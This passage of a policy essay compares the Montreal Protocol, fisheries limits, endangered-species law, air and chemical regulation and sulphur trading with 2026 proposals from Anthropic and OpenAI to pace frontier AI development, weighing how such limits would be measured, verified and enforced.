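The treaty made staying out expensive. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later had to stop selling CFCs to them and buying products from them that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out therefore lost more trade each time another joined. Suppose staying out saves a country 10 in costs, and losing all trade in these goods would cost it 20. If a quarter of the market has joined, staying out costs it 5, so it stays out. If three-quarters have joined, staying out costs it 15, so it joins. In this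 example, joining becomes the better choice once more than half the market has joined. To give the treaty a strong start, its drafters required at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption to ratify it before it could take effect.

Poorer countries needed incentives as well as a threat. They got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to pay the additional cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India, which had held out, joined soon afterwards. The fund has since paid out more than $4 billion.

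Members can also tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list by a two-thirds vote, and the change binds all of them without another round of ratification. In 1987 they agreed to halve CFC use by the end of the century, and by 1992 they had agreed to a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries.

This speed was possible because substitutes could be developed soon. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, had said it could develop them within about five years if regulation created a market. American officials also had little reason to wait for other countries. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated that even if the United States acted alone, cutting CFCs would cost it about $21 billion and bring about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing skin cancers.

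Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, and countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals on its original lists. Scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

The treaty also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although countries reported almost no production. Another team traced about half of the rise to eastern China using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. The stations measured the gas in the air, so nobody needed permission to enter a Chinese factory. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

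The protocol therefore worked without a known danger point. It changed what each country stood to gain by staying out. The players in Barrett and Dannenberg's game could not change those incentives. AI developers have no obvious equivalent of the substitutes, since a safer but less capable model does not do the same job for the customer. No single country has estimated that it would gain overall by stopping alone.

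### The pacing proposals of autumn 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down so that risk prevention could catch up. He outlined legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

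The most specific part is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a much more capable model appears. During that time, its developer could use it for safety research but not to improve the abilities of future models. An agency could extend the period substantially. The aim is to prevent *full recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds its successor with no human involvement or understanding.

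Until such a law exists, Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei's warning that he might extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Separately, the company held some models back from public release until it could improve the filters against misuse.

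Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under the two principles that Downes (2026) quotes, the limits would be "evolving", and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new threshold. Downes considered this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, since members of the Montreal Protocol also changed their limits as they learned more. But they started with numerical limits, and OpenAI has not yet proposed one.

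| Agreement or proposal | What people measure | Who checks | What staying out costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Production and trade in listed chemicals | Governments, and scientists who sample the air | Trade with members |
| Amodei's 60 to 90 days | Days since a much more capable model appeared | An agency and evaluators inside each company | Legal penalties, for developers under American law |
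| Anthropic's 14 days | Days since training ended | Anthropic, and the evaluators it has let in | Reputation |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Perplexity and other tests, then a test of monitoring | Unspecified | Unspecified |

### What the proposals would measure

An advantage of a waiting period is that anyone can check its length. The disputes would be about which models it covers and what a developer may do in the meantime. A company could improve its models in small steps, so that no model is "significantly" more capable than the last. It could also describe a project as safety research when the work would improve a model's abilities too. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a Chinese account of both proposals, reports that Anthropic is cleaning its training data to make its models better behaved. Cleaner data might well make them more capable too.

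Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time these measures would gain. He looked at two milestones, AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all office work.

| Measure | Delay to automated research | Delay to nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, for every improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
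| 14 days, throughout the period of fast progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

He estimated that the six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although he thinks his model puts the figure slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers can keep finding better methods during the delay and use them when training starts. All these figures are very uncertain, but they suggest that a rule about how companies use their best model slows them much more than a single delayed training run does.

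Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day pause absurdly short. He had compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver needs to stop rather than slow down a little. If AI reaches a critical level after six more generations of models, as he assumes for the sake of argument, pausing for 14 days each time adds only 12 weeks. The pause also has to be long enough for somebody to learn something from it. METR spent 11 weeks assessing Anthropic's research, so a similar study would not fit into 14 days but could fit into 90. Amodei defends the 14-day pause on the grounds that it still prevents a new model from starting work on its successor as soon as its training ends.

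OpenAI would measure ability by perplexity, alongside other tests. Davidmanheim pointed out in November that companies' scores aren't directly comparable. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) describes another problem, which Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised on 4 December. Perplexity captures only the first stage of training. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same perplexity score, about 0.904 on the logarithmic scale. But on Anthropic's index of overall ability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5, because OpenAI trained o1 further by rewarding good answers. Kaplan argued that if developers capped only the first stage, they would put more effort into this later training, which may be more dangerous.

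Developers could also game the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still score badly at predicting ordinary text. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good as one of several measures. A similar problem arose under the Montreal Protocol when manufacturers replaced CFCs with other gases, some of which still harmed the ozone layer, though less. Members later added those gases to the list of controlled substances. A perplexity limit would need a similar procedure for updates, because developers will move to whatever the rule leaves out.

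### Who would check, and what a holdout would lose

Scientific American reports that Anthropic's conditions for a pause to hold are that the leading developers take part and that there is a credible way to show they have slowed down. Outsiders cannot detect a training run by sampling the air, so verification has to take place inside the companies. Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the access of an employee, and Anthropic has begun to admit some. They could read the logs to see whether researchers had used a new model too early. OpenAI's essay names no outside verifier. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the essay also leaves open what evidence would show that people can monitor a model well enough.

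Both companies say restraint hurts them when rivals don't join. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Investors seemed less worried about Anthropic, whose shares rose about 8 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One day's trading proves little, and the shares may have risen because investors expected a law that would hold back competitors too. But the rise does suggest that a promise of two weeks per model hurts the company very little, which is why Anthropic can keep the promise alone and also why the promise achieves so little.

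A developer that stays outside OpenAI's proposed limits loses nothing and may gain customers. Amodei's law would change that for companies under American jurisdiction. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objects that the law would burden the wrong companies. According to InfoQ, he said that a sample bill Anthropic had circulated in Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ operations, about a hundredth of what today's largest models use. A start-up that adapted an older model could then need audits and resident evaluators that only a large company can afford. If Sacks has the definition right, this is a serious flaw, but raising the threshold would mostly fix it. Another remedy, similar to the Montreal Protocol's fund, would be for the public or the largest developers to pay for smaller companies' audits.

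Foreign developers are the harder case. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause research now and try hard to negotiate one. Amodei puts more weight on using the American lead to gain time at home. He also wants safety talks with China and strict export controls on advanced chips.

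Those controls look like the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, because both deny outsiders something they need. But a country could escape the protocol's restrictions by joining and following its rules. A Chinese company that adopted a 90-day waiting period and let in evaluators would still be unable to buy the best American chips, so the controls give it no reason to do either. Exporting countries could offer access to chips in return for a verified limit, although they would be strengthening a competitor if the verification failed. They could also follow the protocol's example and have a common waiting period take effect only once developers with, say, two-thirds of the world's advanced chips had accepted it. No developer would then have to hold back alone, which is the situation that led Anthropic to drop its promise.

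## Whether fixed limits or case-by-case weighing protected better

The pacing proposals assume that a shared limit protects people better than case-by-case judgement. Governments have tried both approaches on fish, endangered species, pollutants and acid rain, which allows some comparison of the results. None of the evidence is experimental, because no government has assigned fixed limits at random.

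### Catch limits in America and Europe

Eight regional councils manage fishing in US federal waters. Since 2006 Congress has forbidden them to set a catch limit above the level that their scientific advisers recommend. *Setting an Annual Catch Limit*, a guide from the federal agency NOAA Fisheries, describes the process. The first step is to estimate the overfishing limit, the catch that corresponds to the largest sustainable yield. The advisers then subtract an allowance for scientific uncertainty, and the council can subtract more in case boats catch more than they should. If the overfishing limit is 10,000 tonnes, the advisers might recommend 9,000. The council might then choose 8,500, but it could not go above 9,000, even to protect jobs.

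The councils still make the value judgement by deciding in advance what chance of overfishing they will accept, up to a federal maximum of 50 per cent. The scientists then convert that into a catch limit in tonnes. Even the maximum is an improvement on the summer flounder quota that a federal appeals court threw out in 2000, which had an 18 per cent chance of meeting its target.

In the European Union, ICES, an international scientific body, gives advice, the European Commission proposes quotas, and ministers negotiate the final figures. *Landing the blame* (Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues, 2016) compared about 1,500 quotas from 2001 to 2015 with the scientific advice. About seven in ten exceeded it, and total quotas averaged 20 per cent above it. The excess fell from 33 per cent in 2001 to 7 per cent in 2015. Ministers still exceeded the advice about as often, but by much less. John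 Gummer, a former British fisheries minister quoted in the paper, said the arguments were about conservation only when they concerned another country.

*Overfishing* means catching fish faster than the rate that gives the largest long-term catch. A stock is *overfished* when too few fish are left, regardless of the current catch rate. The latest American figures below come from NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024* and the European ones from the European Commission's *Sustainable fishing in the EU* (2026).

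| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| US stocks subject to overfishing | 41 of 244 (17%) in 2007 | 23 of 372 (6%) in 2024 |
| US stocks that are overfished | 45 of 190 (24%) in 2007 | 42 of 263 (16%) in 2024 |
| North-East Atlantic stocks of EU interest subject to overfishing | 67.5% in 2003 | 20% in 2023, 31% in 2024 |

European ministers reduced overfishing about as much, in proportion, as American councils did, without giving up their power to exceed the advice. America has much less overfishing than Europe, but it also started with much less. The share of stocks being overfished fell by 63 per cent in America and by 54 per cent in Europe, or by 70 per cent if the European comparison stops in 2023. The European series covers only 60 stocks, so the jump in 2024 amounts to six or seven of them.

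The American percentages also make the rule look slightly better than it was. Officials could judge far more stocks in 2024 than in 2007, and most of the additions were healthy, which lowers the percentages even if no stock recovers. The number of overfished stocks hardly changed. The country has rebuilt 51 stocks since 2000, so some of today's 42 overfished stocks are new to the list. But *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a report by the campaign group Ocean Conservancy, cites a government analysis in which 65 per cent of the stocks in rebuilding plans were flat or shrinking. For about half of the 522 stocks that the agency manages, nobody knows whether they are overfished.

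In GEOMAR's *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), Rainer Froese and his colleagues propose that a body as independent as a central bank set catch limits that ministers could not exceed. They blame an "overfishing ratchet", in which ICES overestimates the stock, the Commission often proposes higher catch limits than ICES advised, and ministers sometimes raise them further. In *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* (2025), Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf reply that this would be undemocratic, because science cannot determine whether the Baltic should have more cod or more sprat, or whether a stock should recover slowly so that more fishing businesses survive.

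The American system largely answers that objection, because a council chooses the risk before it knows what the choice will cost in a particular year. But it doesn't deal with errors in the scientific advice, and a cap tied to bad advice will be wrong too, as Canada's rule for northern cod was. A study of 230 stocks worldwide by Edgar and colleagues, reported by GEOMAR, found that scientists had often recommended catches that were too high. Zimmermann and colleagues answer that in 2025 the forecasts for 63 stocks differed from later estimates by an average of 3 per cent. If overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, it could hide large errors for individual stocks. Ministers can also be more cautious than their advisers, as they were from 2020 to 2023, when they set quotas for western Baltic cod below the scientific recommendation.

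### What happened to depleted stocks

Frank and Oremus (2025), in *Regulating Biological Resources*, compared the two systems more closely. They studied a separate American rule, from 1996, for stocks that have already become too small. Once a stock falls below a threshold, often half the size that gives the largest long-term catch, the council must adopt a plan with at least an even chance of rebuilding it. The plan must take no more than ten years unless the biology of the fish makes that impossible. A council can't use the plan's cost as a reason to take longer.

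Europe had no comparable rule until 2013, so Frank and Oremus compared American stocks that fell below their thresholds with European stocks that fell below equivalent ones. Six to ten years later, the American stocks were on average 52 per cent larger relative to the European ones. They also found that American stocks that fell below their thresholds before 1989, when no law required a plan, had shrunk by another 45 per cent five to ten years later.

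The rule was expensive for some crews. Under plans meant to last more than ten years, catches were about 63 per cent lower six to ten years after the stock crossed its threshold. Frank and Oremus estimate that at least 69 per cent of the rebuilt stocks with enough data brought in more fishing revenue over time than they would have without a plan. The estimate leaves out the stocks that never recovered, whose crews gave up income and may have got little in return.

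The result that most challenges the case for the rule is that 20 American stocks without plans recovered as well as the stocks with them. Biologists worked out thresholds for these 20 only later, and found that the stocks had been below them. Frank and Oremus explain that 14 of the 20 either had little commercial value or swam with protected fish, so that restrictions on those fish reduced their catches too. Catches did drop sharply, which supports that explanation. But the same pattern would appear if something else about American fishing had helped all depleted stocks, and in that case the comparison with Europe gives the rule too much credit.

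Some of the fishing also moved to healthy stocks in the same region, which shrank somewhat, and American fish imports roughly doubled between 1990 and 2016. When a country protects its own fish by importing more from elsewhere, its domestic statistics overstate how much it has reduced the damage.

A change in 2010 gives cleaner evidence on the effect of binding limits. Until then, many stocks had no catch limit, or one that was only a target. When limits became mandatory, the share of depleted stocks with catches over the limit fell by half. The councils, boats and fish were the same before and after, so differences between countries can't explain the drop. But the law also introduced measures to hold fisheries accountable for exceeding their limits, and these may have mattered as much as the limits.

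### Species that survived but did not recover

The US Endangered Species Act protects listed species whatever the cost, except from the few projects that its exemption committee or Congress has allowed. In *Extinction and the U.S. Endangered Species Act* (2019), Noah Greenwald and colleagues counted 39 species that had fully recovered. Four had gone extinct after the Act began to protect them, and another 22 possibly had. High Country News' *The Endangered Species Act by the numbers* reports more than 1,600 protected species. So at least 98 per cent have survived, but only about 2 per cent have recovered.

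Many of the surviving species would have survived anyway. To estimate how many would not, Greenwald and colleagues assumed that each species would otherwise have had a 67 per cent chance of dying out within a century, a figure taken from species on an international list of endangered wildlife. If that risk is spread evenly over time, a group of 100 species would lose about 17 in 25 years. Applied to the whole American list, the method gives 291 extinctions prevented. Halving the assumed risk would cut that number by half or slightly more. The estimate in the first version of the paper was roughly 465, which also suggests how much the answer depends on the method.

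Greenwald works for a campaign group, the Center for Biological Diversity, but the larger problem is that the estimate has no comparison group. The economists Paul Ferraro, Craig McIntosh and Monica Ospina tried to supply one in 2007 by matching listed species with similar unlisted ones. They found that listing helped species when it came with substantial government money. Species listed without that money did no better than their matches, and perhaps worse. Many species need active help, such as removing an invasive predator or replanting a forest, which a legal ban on harm doesn't provide.

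The ecologist Erich Eberhard thinks the Act is good at preventing extinction but "isn't succeeding" at helping species recover (Science News Explores, *Has the Endangered Species Act saved species from extinction?*). In a 2022 study, he and two colleagues found that most species had very small populations by the time the government listed them. An estimated 47 species went extinct while officials were considering whether to list them. The law forbids officials to consider cost in that decision, but an understaffed agency can delay listing a species without saying that protection costs too much.

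Canada weighs protection against economic cost openly. An independent scientific committee assesses each species, and the cabinet can decline to list it on economic grounds. The committee considered northern cod endangered, but in 2006 the cabinet declined to list it because of the cost to fishing communities. That left the cod with less legal protection, but Canadians could at least see who had made the decision and why.

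### Clean air without regard to cost

The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on common air pollutants that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the agency may not consider cost when it sets them. States can consider cost when they decide how to meet the limits.

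Combined US emissions of six common pollutants fell by nearly 80 per cent between 1970 and the early 2020s, while the economy roughly quadrupled. Much of the drop came from rules for cars and power stations that are separate from the air limits, and some of those rules take cost into account. The economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone isolated the effect of the limits by comparing counties above and below them in the early 1970s. Pollution fell faster in the counties above the limits, which had to act, and Chay and Greenstone estimated that about 1,300 fewer babies died in 1972 as a result.

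Their study shows that a limit with a duty attached saved lives, but it doesn't show that ignoring cost did. With lead, the EPA protected people by weighing costs against benefits. In 1985 it cut the lead allowed in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent, after its economists calculated that the benefits would be several times the cost, and lead in the air fell sharply. This was one of the agency's greatest successes, and weighing worked because the harm was large and the economists could put numbers on it.

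The ban on considering cost is also harder to follow than it sounds. Scientists have found no level of fine particles or ozone below which all harm stops, so any limit above zero accepts some harm. Regulators have to decide how much, and they may still think about cost even if they can't mention it. In 2011 President Obama asked the EPA to withdraw a stricter ozone limit, citing the burden of regulation on the economy. In 2024 the agency lowered its yearly limit for fine particles from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre. In November 2025, under President Trump, it asked a court to strike down the new limit, arguing that the agency had skipped part of the required review. More than 100 million Americans live in counties where pollution exceeds at least one of the limits.

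### Asbestos and the burden of proof

Congress chose case-by-case weighing for most toxic substances. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the EPA could restrict a chemical that posed an "unreasonable risk", but had to use the least burdensome rule that would protect people adequately. The agency spent ten years building a case against asbestos, which causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases, and in 1989 banned almost all products containing it. The EPA expected the ban to save 148 to 202 lives over 13 years and to cost $450 million to $800 million.

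In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), a federal appeals court struck down most of the EPA's asbestos ban. It found that the agency had not properly assessed the dangers of substitute materials or less drastic options, such as warning labels. Banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would have cost $200 million to $300 million and saved about seven lives, which the court compared with the more than a dozen deaths expected from swallowed toothpicks over the same period.

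The point about those three products was reasonable, because at over $30 million for each life saved, the money could probably do more good elsewhere. But the court made the EPA show that every milder option would fail, and after 1991 the agency largely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under the Act. In the law's first 40 years, the EPA restricted only about five of the tens of thousands of chemicals already on the market.

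The failure therefore had more to do with who carried the burden of proof than with weighing itself. The British workplace rule also compares costs with benefits, but it favours safety, whereas under the American law uncertainty counted against the regulator. The same evidence and arithmetic can lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether a company has to prove a chemical safe or a regulator has to prove it dangerous.

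American asbestos use fell anyway, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to under 1,000 tonnes a year by the mid-2010s. Most manufacturers gave it up because sick workers sued them and customers no longer wanted it. Judging the law by how much asbestos Americans used would therefore overstate its effect.

In 2016 Congress kept the weighing of costs but moved it to a later stage. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. If the risk is unreasonable, the agency must restrict the chemical enough to remove that risk, and it considers cost only when choosing how. In 2024 the agency issued final rules for five chemicals, about as many as in the law's first 40 years. One rule banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos that American companies still imported, and gave some factories up to 12 years to switch. In 2025 the agency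 said it would reconsider this ban but dropped the plan within weeks.

### A cap on sulphur with trading beneath it

Sulphur dioxide from coal-burning power stations causes acid rain, which damages lakes and forests. In 1990 Congress capped the total that American power stations could emit, with a final limit of 8.95 million tons a year from 2010. Each station needed an allowance for every ton it emitted. Under this fixed total, each company weighed its own costs, and a station that could cut its emissions cheaply could sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't, or save them for later.

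Emissions from power stations fell from about 15.7 million tons in 1990 to about 5.1 million in 2010, well under the cap. Almost every company complied. Monitors in the chimneys measured emissions continuously, and a company without enough allowances paid $2,000 and lost one of the next year's allowances for each excess ton. For most of the first decade an allowance cost less than $200, so buying one was much cheaper than paying the penalty.

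Part of the success was luck. Rail freight had become cheaper after Congress deregulated the railways in 1980, which let power stations in the Midwest buy low-sulphur coal from Wyoming. After 2005, cheap natural gas and stricter rules made for other reasons pushed emissions far below the cap.

The cap was probably also too loose. A fixed limit protects people only as well as those who chose it understood the harm, and Congress had mainly been thinking about lakes and forests. In 2005 Lauraine Chestnut and David Mills estimated that the programme would bring benefits of $122 billion a year by 2010, mostly from fewer deaths caused by fine particles, at a cost of $3 billion. With benefits about 40 times the costs, someone who weighed the two would very likely have demanded deeper cuts.

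A national limit on total emissions also doesn't control where the pollution lands. In 2018 Ron Chan and three other economists compared actual emissions in 2002 with what they would have been if power stations couldn't trade. Trading saved companies about $200 million that year, but it also moved emissions towards the crowded East, where they did about $2 billion more damage to health.

European governments accounted for location through critical loads, the habitat limits that later caused trouble over Dutch nitrogen. In 1985 many of them agreed to cut sulphur emissions by the same 30 per cent. In 1994 they gave each country its own target, using a computer model to find cheap combinations of cuts that would bring the most sensitive places closer to their critical loads. They aimed to close about 60 per cent of the gap because closing all of it seemed too expensive. The share of the EU's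 ecosystems receiving more acid than their critical loads fell from 43 per cent in 1980 to 7 per cent in 2010. The switch from coal to gas and the collapse of heavy industry in eastern Europe account for some of the fall.

| Field | Fixed limit | Weighing | What happened | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries | US catch limits and rebuilding plans | EU ministers' quotas | Overfishing fell by similar proportions, and depleted US stocks grew more | Depleted US stocks without plans grew too |
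| Species | US ban on harming listed species | Canada's cabinet decides on listing | At least 98% of US listed species survived and about 2% recovered | The number saved depends on an assumed extinction rate |
| Pollutants | US air limits | US toxic-substances law before 2016 | Air became much cleaner, while few chemicals faced restrictions | The old chemicals law put the burden of proof on the regulator |
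| Acid rain | US cap on total sulphur | Trading under the cap, and Europe's partial targets | Large cuts on both continents | Cheaper low-sulphur coal, gas and industrial decline |

### Why hard caps may look better than they are

Governments don't choose rules at random, and if they adopt hard caps mainly for problems that are easy to solve, the caps will look effective even if they make no difference. Suppose there are 20 environmental problems, and governments solve 90 per cent of the easy ones and 30 per cent of the hard ones whichever rule they use. They put hard caps on eight of the ten easy problems and two of the ten hard ones, and weigh costs against benefits for the rest. On average they will solve 78 per cent of the problems with caps and 42 per cent of the others, even though the choice of rule had no effect.

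Cheap substitutes can make a problem easy, and they clearly helped with sulphur and the gases that the Montreal Protocol banned. But they don't explain the whole pattern. The asbestos ban failed in court even though asbestos had substitutes for most uses, and Congress gave endangered species one of the strictest rules even though their habitat has no substitute.

Differences in measurement may also explain some of these results. A monitor in a chimney gives regulators a reliable figure every hour, which lets them enforce a cap. Fish are much harder to count, and both America and Europe have struggled to do it. Measurement may therefore explain why the sulphur cap worked smoothly, but it explains less of the difference between American and European fisheries.

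Enforcement is the rival explanation with the most support. Frank and Oremus found that fish stocks whose boats stayed within their limits tended to grow, while many of those whose boats exceeded them shrank. Most of the stocks with boats over the limit were in New England, under the same national law as the rest. A 2019 study for the European Commission found that most of the fishing boats it checked had engines more powerful than their licences allowed. A country that writes strict rules may also enforce them, so comparing countries can't fully separate the effect of the rules from the effect of enforcement.

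Selection can also make hard caps look worse than they are. Officials list a species when it is already in serious trouble, and a rebuilding plan begins only after a stock has become too small. Even a good rule will fail often if it applies only to emergencies.

### How AI compares with these cases

AI meets few of these conditions. A less capable model is a poor substitute for a more capable one, so limiting capability itself is expensive. But safeguards such as filters for dangerous biology questions cost a developer fairly little, so a strict rule against releasing a dangerous model without them is more like the sulphur cap than the closure of a fishery.

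Harm from AI is hard to measure, because no instrument records how many attacks a model has made possible. Enforcement is also weak. Developers mostly judge themselves, and California's maximum fine of $1 million is small for a company with billions in revenue. The sulphur penalty, by contrast, worked because it was more than ten times the cost of complying.

AI developers are easier to monitor than fishing boats because there are fewer of them. The EU fleet has nearly 69,000 boats, too many for inspectors to be on all of them. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so a regulator could place full-time evaluators inside every one. Stolen or openly published weights would weaken this advantage.

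A catch limit also restricts the harmful activity itself, since the fishing season is supposed to end once boats have landed the quota. Most capability thresholds only trigger safeguards, so the good record of binding catch limits is weak evidence that they would work. That record is more relevant to Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would restrict the use of the model.

The closest fisheries counterpart to a capability threshold is the stock size that triggers a rebuilding plan. When a stock falls below that size, the fishery council must adopt a plan with at least an even chance of rebuilding it by a stated date, though fishing can continue. New England's stocks also fell below their thresholds and got plans, but boats there often caught more than the plans allowed, and many of the stocks kept shrinking. AI frameworks describe their thresholds in some detail, but they rarely state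 how likely the safeguards must be to work.
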